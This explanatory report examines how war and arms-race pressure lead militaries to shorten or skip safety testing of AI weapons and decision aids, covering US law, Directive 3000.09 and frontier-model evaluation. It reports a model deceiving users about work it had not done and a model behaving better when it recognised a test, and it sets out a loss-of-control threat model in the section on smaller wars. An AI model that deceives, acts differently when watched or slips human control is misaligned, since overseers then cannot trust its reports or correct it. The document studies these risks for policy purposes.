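# Wartime deployment as a way AI systems avoid normal safety evaluation

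## What is normal safety evaluation, and how can it be skipped?

Armed forces normally test a new weapon before they buy it in large numbers. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, normally test them for dangerous abilities before release. War gives both a reason to hurry and cut testing short, and armed forces have used AI systems in combat in the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The concern is that testing will still be cut short after the fighting ends.

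The claim has four steps. War creates pressure to field a system at once. Armed forces respond by shortening, postponing or dropping its testing. The exception then becomes standard practice, which is called normalization. Finally, the systems, or the habit of approving them this way, spread to police, armed groups and the AI companies themselves. The sequence can fail at any step. An army might rush a drone to the front and return to its old rules a year later, or a police force might buy a battlefield system and test it properly.

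Militaries may also skip evaluation because of peacetime rivalry rather than war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the first AI chief at the Pentagon (the US defense department), warned that if fear of losing to China drives the schedule, forces will discover on the battlefield that their systems do not work as intended.

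### How armed forces test a weapon

The American system is a useful example because statute spells out much of it. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, distinguishes two kinds of testing. Developer testing, which the Pentagon calls developmental testing, compares a system with its specification. If the contract calls for a camera that recognizes a truck at two kilometres, engineers measure whether it does. The contractor and the military services' test centres share this work. Operational testing puts the same camera in the hands of ordinary soldiers under realistic conditions, with dust, jamming and hidden trucks. It can reveal that a system fully meets its specification but is still useless in combat. Each service has an independent organization for operational testing, under the guidance of the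 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that dates from 1983.

Under the United States Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until initial operational testing is complete. The contractor's employees may take part in the testing only in jobs they would also do when the system goes to war, and simulation alone does not count. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law requires a finished test and a report, but not a good result. It also covers cases where the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, in which case the report follows "as soon as practicable".

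A further limit is based on cost. According to the Defense Science Board, a major program needs more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The central oversight list had about 270 programs in 2023. A cheap drone or a software licence can fall far below these thresholds, and how much it is tested then depends on department policy and the military service buying it.

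A new weapon also needs a legal check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this weapon review itself, and the article provides for no outside inspector. The United States never ratified the protocol, but long-standing American policy also requires legal reviews of new systems, as Lawfare notes. Test results can supply the evidence for these reviews. For example, a lawyer judging whether a missile's software can tell a tank from a bus needs to know how often it fails to. Cutting the trials leaves the lawyer with less evidence, even if the review process stays the same.

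The review also has gaps when applied to AI. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare". It is therefore unclear whether a monthly software update requires a new review, or whether a program that only ranks targets requires one at all.

Machine learning also makes testing harder. Conventional hardware does the same thing each time under the same conditions, so engineers can repeat their measurements. Goussac and Boulanin explain that for a system that learned its behaviour from data, engineers depend mainly on simulations and operational trials, which only partly show how it might fail. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) imagine a target recognizer that excels in clear weather and fails in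 fog. They add that an AI model could reach level 7 of 9 on the standard scale of technology readiness, which means a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

A short trial can miss a high failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty flawless runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent, and lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 flawless runs. The bound holds only for conditions like those of the trial, so a system tested in clear weather would need about 300 more flawless runs in fog to establish the same bound there.

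### How companies test a frontier model

A frontier model has no single mission to test it against, so its developer mostly tests whether it could cause harm. Pre-release evaluation covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and behaviour, such as lying to users or resisting shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly separates ability from propensity, since proof that a model can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it. The developer runs most of these tests, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run some. The developer then publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. Its safety framework, a separate document, sets out in advance which abilities would call for which safeguards, or for withholding a model from release.

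*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on two system cards from 2025. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the model sometimes knowingly deceived users in conversations typical of real use, for instance by claiming to have done things it had not. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that in some tests for misbehaviour the model indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be facing a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with that awareness, so a good score may partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested.

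According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities generally examine one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several. Some developers withhold the results because they are sensitive. It is still unclear whether such tests overstate or understate the danger.

The law requires only part of this evaluation. California's 2025 statute on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. No US federal statute requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

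### Why one kind of test cannot stand in for the other

Weapon testing and AI model testing developed separately, but both now have to cover the same products. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to deploy frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). A model on these networks may have done well in all of its developer's evaluations, but that is little evidence of how reliably it identifies military targets, because the evaluations were not designed to measure that.

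A military test has the opposite weakness. It measures performance on a task written into a requirement, and a requirement for a planning tool is unlikely to mention hidden objectives. CNAS describes an experiment that shows how a test can miss such a fault. Researchers trained an agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand edge. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced identical scores until then, so the agent would have passed a trial on the original courses.

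Civilian and military standards sometimes conflict. A model's refusal to help plan an attack counts as a success in a civilian evaluation, but an army that wants a planning aid would consider it a malfunction. CNAS observes that developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while security work routinely requires withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force with discrimination. Only limited research has examined whether a military setting changes a model's tendency to misbehave.

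Efforts to close the gap are recent. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of scored questions, that covers military doctrine and the law of war. The questions are multiple choice, which makes the scoring reliable but, as the paper acknowledges, limits what it can claim. A model that picks the lawful option from a list may not come up with it unprompted during a long planning task. The paper nonetheless proposes using the benchmark to screen models for procurement, which seems ambitious. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls proper benchmarking studies for national security "few and far between".

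Perhaps no benchmark is enough on its own. An article in War on the Rocks argues that central evaluation will never cover every tactical use, so the people who plan operations with a model have to check its quality as they go. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) finds that the Pentagon has adopted language models far faster than anyone has learned to test them for such work. The safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf argued in DefenseScoop that four commercial models the Pentagon was adopting would probably miss the thresholds it normally expects of critical systems, though she inferred this from published results of civilian tests, not from a military test. CNAS reports that the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

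### Autonomous weapons, terminal guidance and decision-support systems

Military AI systems fail in different ways, and evidence about one type does not carry over to another.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its software recognizes a radar, then dives on it. Testers have to establish how often the software picks a wrong target in places its designers never saw. Much depends on these tests because, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no operator is in continuous control. For certain autonomous weapons, the department's Directive 3000.09 also requires approval by top officials.

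Terminal guidance is a narrower task. A pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, the software locks on, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A human has usually chosen the target, so the main things to test are how often the drone hits it and how often the lock shifts to something else nearby, both of which can be measured at a test range.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions, and a human approves them. Measuring the system's error rate is not enough. A proper test has to include the human reviewers, because the harm from a bad suggestion depends on how long they look at it, what else they can see, and how prone they are to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists human-machine teaming and "calibrated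 trust", meaning trust that matches the system's real reliability, among the things to measure. But the department's guidebook on autonomous systems excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, and the weapon review may not cover them either. Decision-support systems therefore seem to have the fewest fixed requirements, even though they are the hardest type to test.

A system's classification can also change. A software update alone could turn a drone with terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon. Testers may not even know that a system contains AI. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns of "hidden AI" inside larger systems and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose it.

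### Four things that "skipping" can mean

The complaint that a system skipped its evaluation can describe quite different events. These examples are invented:

- No test: a brigade buys fifty drones from a start-up and flies them at the enemy the same week.
- A shorter test: a ministry cuts the trial of a targeting program from six months to three weeks, and leaves out night and winter.
- A test postponed until after fielding: an army deploys an autonomous interceptor in March and schedules the operational test for the following year.
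- Combat use counted as the test: a manufacturer submits video of a thousand strikes in place of a range trial, and the ministry accepts it.

A shorter test is not always a worse one. The Defense Science Board wanted faster testing because years can pass between when a program sets its requirements and its final operational test, by which time the enemy has changed. It urged the Pentagon to test continuously instead of in separate stages. According to Goussac and Boulanin, Britain's defence ministry now aims to deliver a minimum usable version quickly and improve it with experience. Whether a compressed schedule skips evaluation depends on which conditions were dropped from the trial and whether anyone covered them by other means. The invented ministry did skip part of the evaluation, since nobody knows how the program performs in snow.

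The effect of postponing a test depends largely on whether the test ever takes place and whether anyone could still withdraw the system if it failed. Withdrawal is harder by then because units have trained on the interceptor and built their plans around it, and the factory has orders to fill.

Combat use has some value as evidence. The top level of the technology readiness scale that Browne and Bailey criticize is a system proven in its operational environment, and no test range can reproduce a real enemy. But the thousand videos show strikes that somebody chose to record and submit, and a crew that hit the wrong truck may never have found out.

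## Why does war push armies to deploy before testing is done?

If an army at war holds back a useful system for six more months of trials, it may lose soldiers whom the system would have saved. Its commanders have to weigh those deaths against the harm the system could do if it is faulty.

### The trade-off between delay and faults

An inequality makes the choice explicit. An army that wants to minimize expected deaths should field a system now, without further testing, if:

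*d* × *t* > (*p* − *p′*) × *h*

The left side is the harm from waiting, where *d* is the number of deaths per month that the system would prevent and *t* is the length of the extra testing in months. The right side is the benefit of testing. Here *p* is the probability of a serious fault if the army fields the system today, *p′* is the probability if it first finishes the tests and repairs what they reveal, and *h* is the number of deaths such a fault would cause.

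In an invented example, a system would save 20 lives a month, but it may have a fault that would kill 200 people. Six months of testing would cut the probability of the fault from 0.30 to 0.05. Waiting would lose 20 × 6 = 120 lives, while testing would prevent (0.30 − 0.05) × 200 = 50 expected deaths, so the army should field the system at once. In peacetime, nobody is dying for lack of the system, so waiting would lose almost no lives and the army should test first. The decision switches from testing to immediate use when the system would save more than about 8 lives a month (50 ÷ 6), even though the system and its fault are the same.

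Armies can also run a partial test. Suppose a one-month trial would catch the most obvious faults and cut the probability to 0.10.

| Choice | Deaths from delay | Expected deaths from a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 0 | 0.30 × 200 = 60 | 60 |
| Test for one month | 20 | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 40 |
| Test for six months | 120 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 130 |

With these numbers, the short trial results in the fewest deaths, so the war is a good reason to shorten the test but not to skip it.

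Things other than war can also make *d* large. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that introducing the cars when they are merely better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

Skipping a test may also save less time than commanders hope. *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that oversight of operational testing had led to only limited increases in the cost and length of weapons programs. A delay that hardly matters in a ten-year program could still lead to deaths at the front, but an army that wants to go faster may save more time by fixing its contracts or factories.

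Commanders see casualties every day and can estimate *d*, but *p* is hard to get right before testing, because testing is meant to establish it. A confident developer might put *p* at 0.10 instead of 0.30, which would shrink the apparent benefit of six months' testing from 50 lives to 10.

### Who is missing from the sum

An army may count only its own soldiers' deaths. If the hypothetical fault would also kill 400 civilians, counting them raises *h* from 200 to 600. Testing then prevents 150 expected deaths, more than the 120 that waiting would cause, so testing first becomes the better choice.

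An army can easily overlook later users too. A police force that buys the system after the war inherits any fault the army left in it, and might use it in a crowded city. Other countries can also suffer, for example if the software mistakes a neutral ship for an enemy one and draws another state into the war. An army therefore bears all the harm from waiting but only part of the harm from a fault, so it will tend to field systems too early even if it estimates its own losses perfectly.

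Some of the harm an army overlooks when it deploys AI before testing is done may fall on the army itself. CNAS (2019) argued that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

### Jamming, adaptation, staff shortages and rivals

Jamming makes terminal guidance more valuable because a remotely piloted drone may never reach its target once the enemy cuts the radio link. But without the link, the pilot cannot correct the software's mistakes.

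Test results can go out of date when the enemy adapts. One example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that relies on satellite navigation, not AI. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, relays a statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Patt said the shell's success rate was 70 percent when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Confidential Ukrainian assessments reported in the Sun Journal also put the rate below 10 percent, but describe a decline over several months. On either timetable, the results of a six-month trial could have been out of date by the time it ended.

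Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, concludes that armies should learn more from combat and rely less on laboratory results, which correlate poorly with performance in combat once the enemy deploys countermeasures. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles before diving on a target. When operators report a weakness, the manufacturer responds within weeks. The evidence that this produces a better weapon is weaker, since the 77.7 percent hit rate Ruzic cites is Russia's own claim. He also concedes that reliability suffers and that secrecy limits public checks on how often the drones fail.

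Enemy adaptation can also weaken the case for haste. If the enemy learns to defeat the hypothetical system after six weeks, fielding it at once saves about 30 lives instead of 120, fewer than the 50 that testing would save. Fielding early is worthwhile only if the manufacturer can keep updating the system, and each update may need testing too.

Long wars also leave armies short of trained people. An army with too few intelligence analysts may compare an untested targeting program with having no one to do the work, and almost any program looks useful by that standard. The same shortage makes testing harder, because the engineers and experienced operators who could run a realistic trial are needed at the front.

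Finally, fear that an enemy will field a system first can push an army to hurry even in peacetime. Suppose planners see a 10 percent chance that six months of testing would give a rival an advantage that leads to 1,000 more deaths in a future war. Waiting then adds 100 expected deaths, twice as many as the test would be expected to prevent.

American policy now follows similar reasoning. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future". Staff must treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. In effect, the strategy assumes that the left side of the inequality is always larger, and it gives no figures to support this. Staff must also weigh risks "as if we were at war", and the strategy lists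 test and evaluation among the policies that delay fielding.

The memo is better evidence for the effect of rivalry than for the effect of war. CNAS (2021) said that military competition over AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, but warned that the perception of a race could still lead countries to cut corners on testing. Unlike a war, which eventually ends, a race "for the foreseeable future" has no clear point at which to restore the old rules.

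### How an exception becomes a habit

When a war ends, *d* falls and the inequality again favours testing. Two theories, one developed to explain a space accident and the other to explain the growth of government, suggest why an army might still keep its shortcuts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts the disaster. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), because cold could weaken the rubber O-ring seals. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

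In the archives, Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen problems with the seals on earlier flights, applied a fix and watched the shuttle return safely, so the agency came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Reviewers started each time from the risk accepted in the previous review, and the standard slipped a little at a time. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that engineers and managers came to "carry on as if nothing was wrong" despite repeated evidence of a problem.

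Armies could gradually cut weapons testing in the same way. An army might skip the winter trial for one drone, hear of no accident, and then skip both the winter and night trials for the next. But a run of good results is weak evidence of safety, as it is in a short trial. If a shortcut leads to disaster one time in 25, an army still has about a 66 percent chance of using it ten times without one.

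According to Astronomy, the leading explanation of Challenger before Vaughan's book was groupthink, in which members of a group put harmony ahead of criticism. NASA staff were overconfident, and the engineers who objected were easier to dismiss because they came from an outside firm. An independent tester with the standing to object would help against groupthink, while the gradual slippage Vaughan describes calls for comparing every system with the original standard instead of the last exception.

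Vaughan also chose the case behind the theory after a disaster, so it cannot be used to estimate how often organizations are right to accept an anomaly. The official investigation into the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, on which Vaughan served, reached similar findings. This adds some support, but both accidents happened at one agency. Emergency purchases in wartime also begin differently, because officials know they are making an exception. Vaughan's account fits later purchases better, once people have stopped thinking of them as exceptions.

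Standards can also fall because people redefine them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives that favour rapid military adoption. What an organization measures also matters. The Pentagon's strategy requires monthly reports on how fast its leading AI projects deploy, but sets no corresponding measure of how often they fail.

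The economist Robert Higgs explained persistence differently in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of twentieth-century American government. He argued that the government takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up only some of them afterwards, so it ends up larger than it would otherwise have been, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, stress that Higgs's explanation includes ideology and the limits on government as well as the crisis itself. People who have lived with a new power may come to see it as normal. A war might also leave behind an emergency weapons-purchasing office whose staff and suppliers would lose out if it closed.

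Critics doubt that crises explain so much of the growth of government. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also already growing before the First World War. A similar test for weapons would compare armed forces that have been at war with those that have not. If those that have not been at war have shortened their trials just as much, war is probably not the main cause.

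The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, questioned whether any mechanism makes emergency powers stick and whether it would be bad if they did. They also considered a ratchet in the opposite direction, toward more liberty. Their question about whether persistence is bad also applies to testing shortcuts that outlast a war, which are a problem only if the dropped tests would have caught something. If an army discovers in wartime that half of its old trials revealed nothing useful, it should keep the shorter schedule in peacetime.

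### Smaller wars and loss of control

So far the harm has come from systems that work badly. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider a more extreme danger they call loss of control, in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy and pursue aims their operators cannot reliably predict, restrain or override. They describe three ways that conflicts other than those between great powers could make it more likely. These conflicts include civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a weaker state.

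The deployment pathway follows the same logic as the inequality. Making an AI system reliably follow human intentions takes time and money, and a government that fears defeat may accept one that follows them imperfectly. Kempkey and colleagues have in mind systems connected to military command, logistics and intelligence, where a hidden aim could do far more damage than it could in a single drone.

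The affordance pathway concerns what the system has permission to do, such as access secret communications or issue orders without approval. A state worn down by a long war may give software these powers because it lacks the staff to do the work, and it would then also lack the staff to supervise the software.

The detection pathway concerns what happens after something goes wrong. Governments that expect a decisive advantage from moving first may build AI systems into their infrastructure in ways that are hard to undo. Many AI systems on different sides may also interact in ways nobody tested. Outside monitors may be unable to get reliable information from a war zone or tell whether an AI system caused an incident. Even if they can, there may be nobody with the access or authority to shut it down.

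Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study. They break the risks of great-power war and terrorism into factors and judge which way each would move, but they don't do this for loss of control because the evidence could not support it. They cite two AI security incidents from July 2026, one at the UK AI Security Institute and one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but both happened during tests, not wars. The argument also rests on the assumptions that warring parties can obtain very capable models and that using safer models means giving up some speed or performance. If a safe model performed just as well, a government in a hurry would have no reason to choose a less safe one. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether smaller wars add much to the pressure from ordinary AI competition.

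### Do commanders at war prefer reliable systems?

War could also make armies more careful. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that a commander may avoid an unpredictable system because a failure in battle could be devastating. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI might also make nuclear decision-makers more cautious about using algorithms for early warning.

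Some evidence from Ukraine supports this. Clark, in *US Military Will Need More, Not Less, Access to Electromagnetic Spectrum*, notes that Ukrainian forces stopped using Excalibur shells and American guided bombs until the weapons could better resist jamming. Ukraine also paused further orders of the HX-2, an AI-equipped attack drone from the German company Helsing, after problems in frontline trials, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026) in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*. Bloomberg's sources described trouble at take-off and missing AI components. Helsing rejected several of the claims, including the reported high rate of failed launches, and called the hit rate of the first flights encouraging.

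A DW reporter later watched a Ukrainian crew try to use an HX-2 (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start on the first attempt. The crew then launched the drone but had to abandon the mission because clouds made navigation difficult. On its next mission, the crew hit a truck. A sergeant in the unit said that Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had also performed badly at first, but that the company had improved it in response to complaints and it had since hit more than half of its targets in the area.

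Commanders at war evidently do not accept whatever a manufacturer sends them. But these soldiers discovered the faults after the weapons had reached the front, so their caution did not prevent early deployment. Caution also works best on faults that a crew can see. A crew will complain the same day about a motor that will not start, but could miss a rare error in choosing targets for months.

Soldiers' caution may also fade. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed Americans who coordinate airstrikes and found some distrust of uncrewed aircraft, according to a critique of the study, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepted that the survey had identified real limitations but predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

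## What rules allow the United States to deploy first and test later?

An American military service can often field an AI system early without breaking any rule, because the rules contain exceptions. Some exceptions require an emergency, but others also apply in peacetime. Since May 2025, the Pentagon has also cut back the office that oversees operational testing, and its leaders have pressed staff to deploy AI faster.

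### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). It requires a review by senior officials for certain autonomous weapons, in addition to the usual testing and legal checks.

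The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires this review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check its design and test plans. For example, the weapon must be able to complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions.

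The weapon needs approval again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research among the approving officials. By then, tests should have covered realistic conditions and an enemy's likely countermeasures. The officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended, and that lawyers have completed their review.

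The directive sets no numerical pass mark. Testing must be proportionate to the possible consequences of hitting the wrong target, so a large missile presumably needs stronger evidence than a small drone. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Officials can therefore accept some risk in return for a military benefit, even without an emergency.

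Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply these standards. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Which weapons are exempt

The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes terminal guidance if the operator chooses the target. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, but not a whole class. A drone that an operator sends against one particular column of tanks is therefore exempt. If the drone may attack any tank of a certain model that it finds, it counts as autonomous and needs a review.

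The Pentagon also exempts from review some autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be able to intervene, and the weapon may select only equipment as its target. The weapon has to be autonomous because such attacks are fast, but their speed doesn't justify skipping a review that takes place long before anyone fires it. A better justification is that navies have relied on automatic defensive guns for decades. Limiting the targets to equipment protects people less than it may appear to, because an aircraft or a truck can have a crew.

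In 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a robot dog. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to protect, so the case for skipping the review seems weaker.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, or any system that is not a weapon. Many decision-support systems are probably exempt because they do not count as weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, although officials would still have to decide whether a program that only ranks targets for a human is "selecting" them.

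The directive requires developer testing and realistic operational testing even for weapons that do not need the senior review. This applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or whether its central test office oversees them. The directive also calls for programs to document why a weapon does not need the review. But for a cheap drone, the military service buying it still largely decides how much testing is enough.

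### The waiver for "urgent military need"

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define the phrase, set a time limit on the waiver, or require a review once the emergency is over.

The waiver covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review, so on paper a service cannot use the waiver to send an untested autonomous weapon into battle. But the senior review is where officials outside the service confirm that the tests took place and were good enough. Suppose the Navy has tested an autonomous boat only in calm water. The reviewing officials could insist on results from rough seas before approving it, but after a waiver the Navy would have to raise the problem itself.

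Congress has since made the waiver harder to use unnoticed. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing one. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its likely duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Congress may still learn of a waiver only after troops have started using the weapon, and the law does not limit how long a waiver can last.

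### Faster ways to buy weapons

Other shortcuts apply to weapons with or without AI. Urgent operational needs procedures cover gaps in military capability that could lead to deaths in a current or approaching conflict. A combatant commander, who directs American forces in one region or type of operation, reports the gap, and the Pentagon tries to fill it within two years, often with equipment that already exists.

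The law behind these procedures dates from 2002 and is now part of Title 10 of the United States Code. It calls for an operational assessment, which is quicker and less thorough than a full operational test. The person who decides on deployment must be told of any faults the assessment finds, but the procedures may not make a fault the determining factor in that decision. Congress deliberately allowed the Pentagon to field a system with known faults in an emergency. This is easier to defend than fielding a system with unknown faults, because commanders can warn troops about known faults and limit how they use the system.

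Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 for programs that can deliver a working prototype, or a product based on proven technology, within five years. Programs can use it without an emergency. The law does not count them as major programs, so the rule that full production must wait for operational testing does not automatically apply to them.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) reports that the test office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, worry that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests and some live-fire tests. Live-fire tests measure how well a weapon works against real targets or survives being hit. The officers' concern is not evidence that any program chose the middle tier for this reason. However, GAO describes the middle tier as a growing area, which makes the loophole more important.

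Directive 3000.09 closes part of this gap for autonomous weapons. A middle-tier prototype that a service puts into operational use counts as fielded and needs a senior review unless it is exempt. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The boundary between experiments and fielding may become harder to enforce, because the January 2026 AI strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which the department gives AI systems to operators, gathers feedback within days and updates the systems faster than an enemy can adapt.

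### When a software update needs a new review

The directive also covers changes to weapons that are already in use. Testers can describe a weapon's software as a set of operating states, such as searching or attacking, together with a matrix that shows which state can follow which. Imagine a drone that tracks a vehicle and then asks its operator for permission to attack:

| Current state | Can go to search | Can go to track | Can ask operator | Can attack |
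|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | No |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Ask operator | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

An update that changes the last entry in the "Track" row from "No" to "Yes" would let the drone attack without human approval. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon and would need a senior review unless one of the exemptions applies. Changes to the matrix may also require a new operational test of the whole system.

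Retraining the same drone to recognize vehicles better would not change the matrix. The directive still requires testers to check that the update has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. But an autonomous weapon that officials have already approved needs another senior review only if the new version differs substantially from the approved one and falls outside the scope of that approval. Relevant differences include changes in its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment and likely enemy countermeasures. Moving a weapon from the desert to a city could therefore require another review even if its software stays the same.

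The directive does not say how large a difference must be to count as "substantial". The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, and a working group of officials gives advice when asked. A service that wants to deploy a weapon quickly is therefore the first to judge whether the weapon needs review.

Ten small updates could also add up to a large change, which staff may miss if they compare each version only with the one before it. NASA's engineers gradually came to accept problems with the shuttle's seals in much the same way. As written, the directive avoids this problem because it uses the version that officials approved as the baseline.

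Frequent updates would require a great deal of testing. As noted earlier, showing that a system meets a 1 percent limit on failures takes 300 flawless runs for each set of conditions. A team that tested in clear weather, fog, snow and darkness would therefore need about 1,200 runs for every update that might affect performance. Simulation could make that many runs practical, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulator.

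### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to reduce the office's workforce and immediately eliminate functions that were redundant or not legally required. In June 2026, GAO reported that the office had cut its civilian staff heavily, including action officers, and that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

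The office's oversight list shrank from about 270 weapon programs in 2023 to 173 in 2025. Action officers still said they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of some secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee.

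GAO concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, but it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Some of the evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size. The evidence shows weaker oversight but does not show a rise in faulty weapons.

Supporters of the cuts can point out that the office mainly guides and oversees tests, while the military services carry them out. If three organizations examine the same test plan and raise the same questions, removing one saves time with little loss of safety. Hegseth argued more broadly in a January 2026 speech, calling it "unacceptable" that the Pentagon's staff and committee work took months or years. The Defense Science Board did not object to testing itself, but it also thought the old process was too slow.

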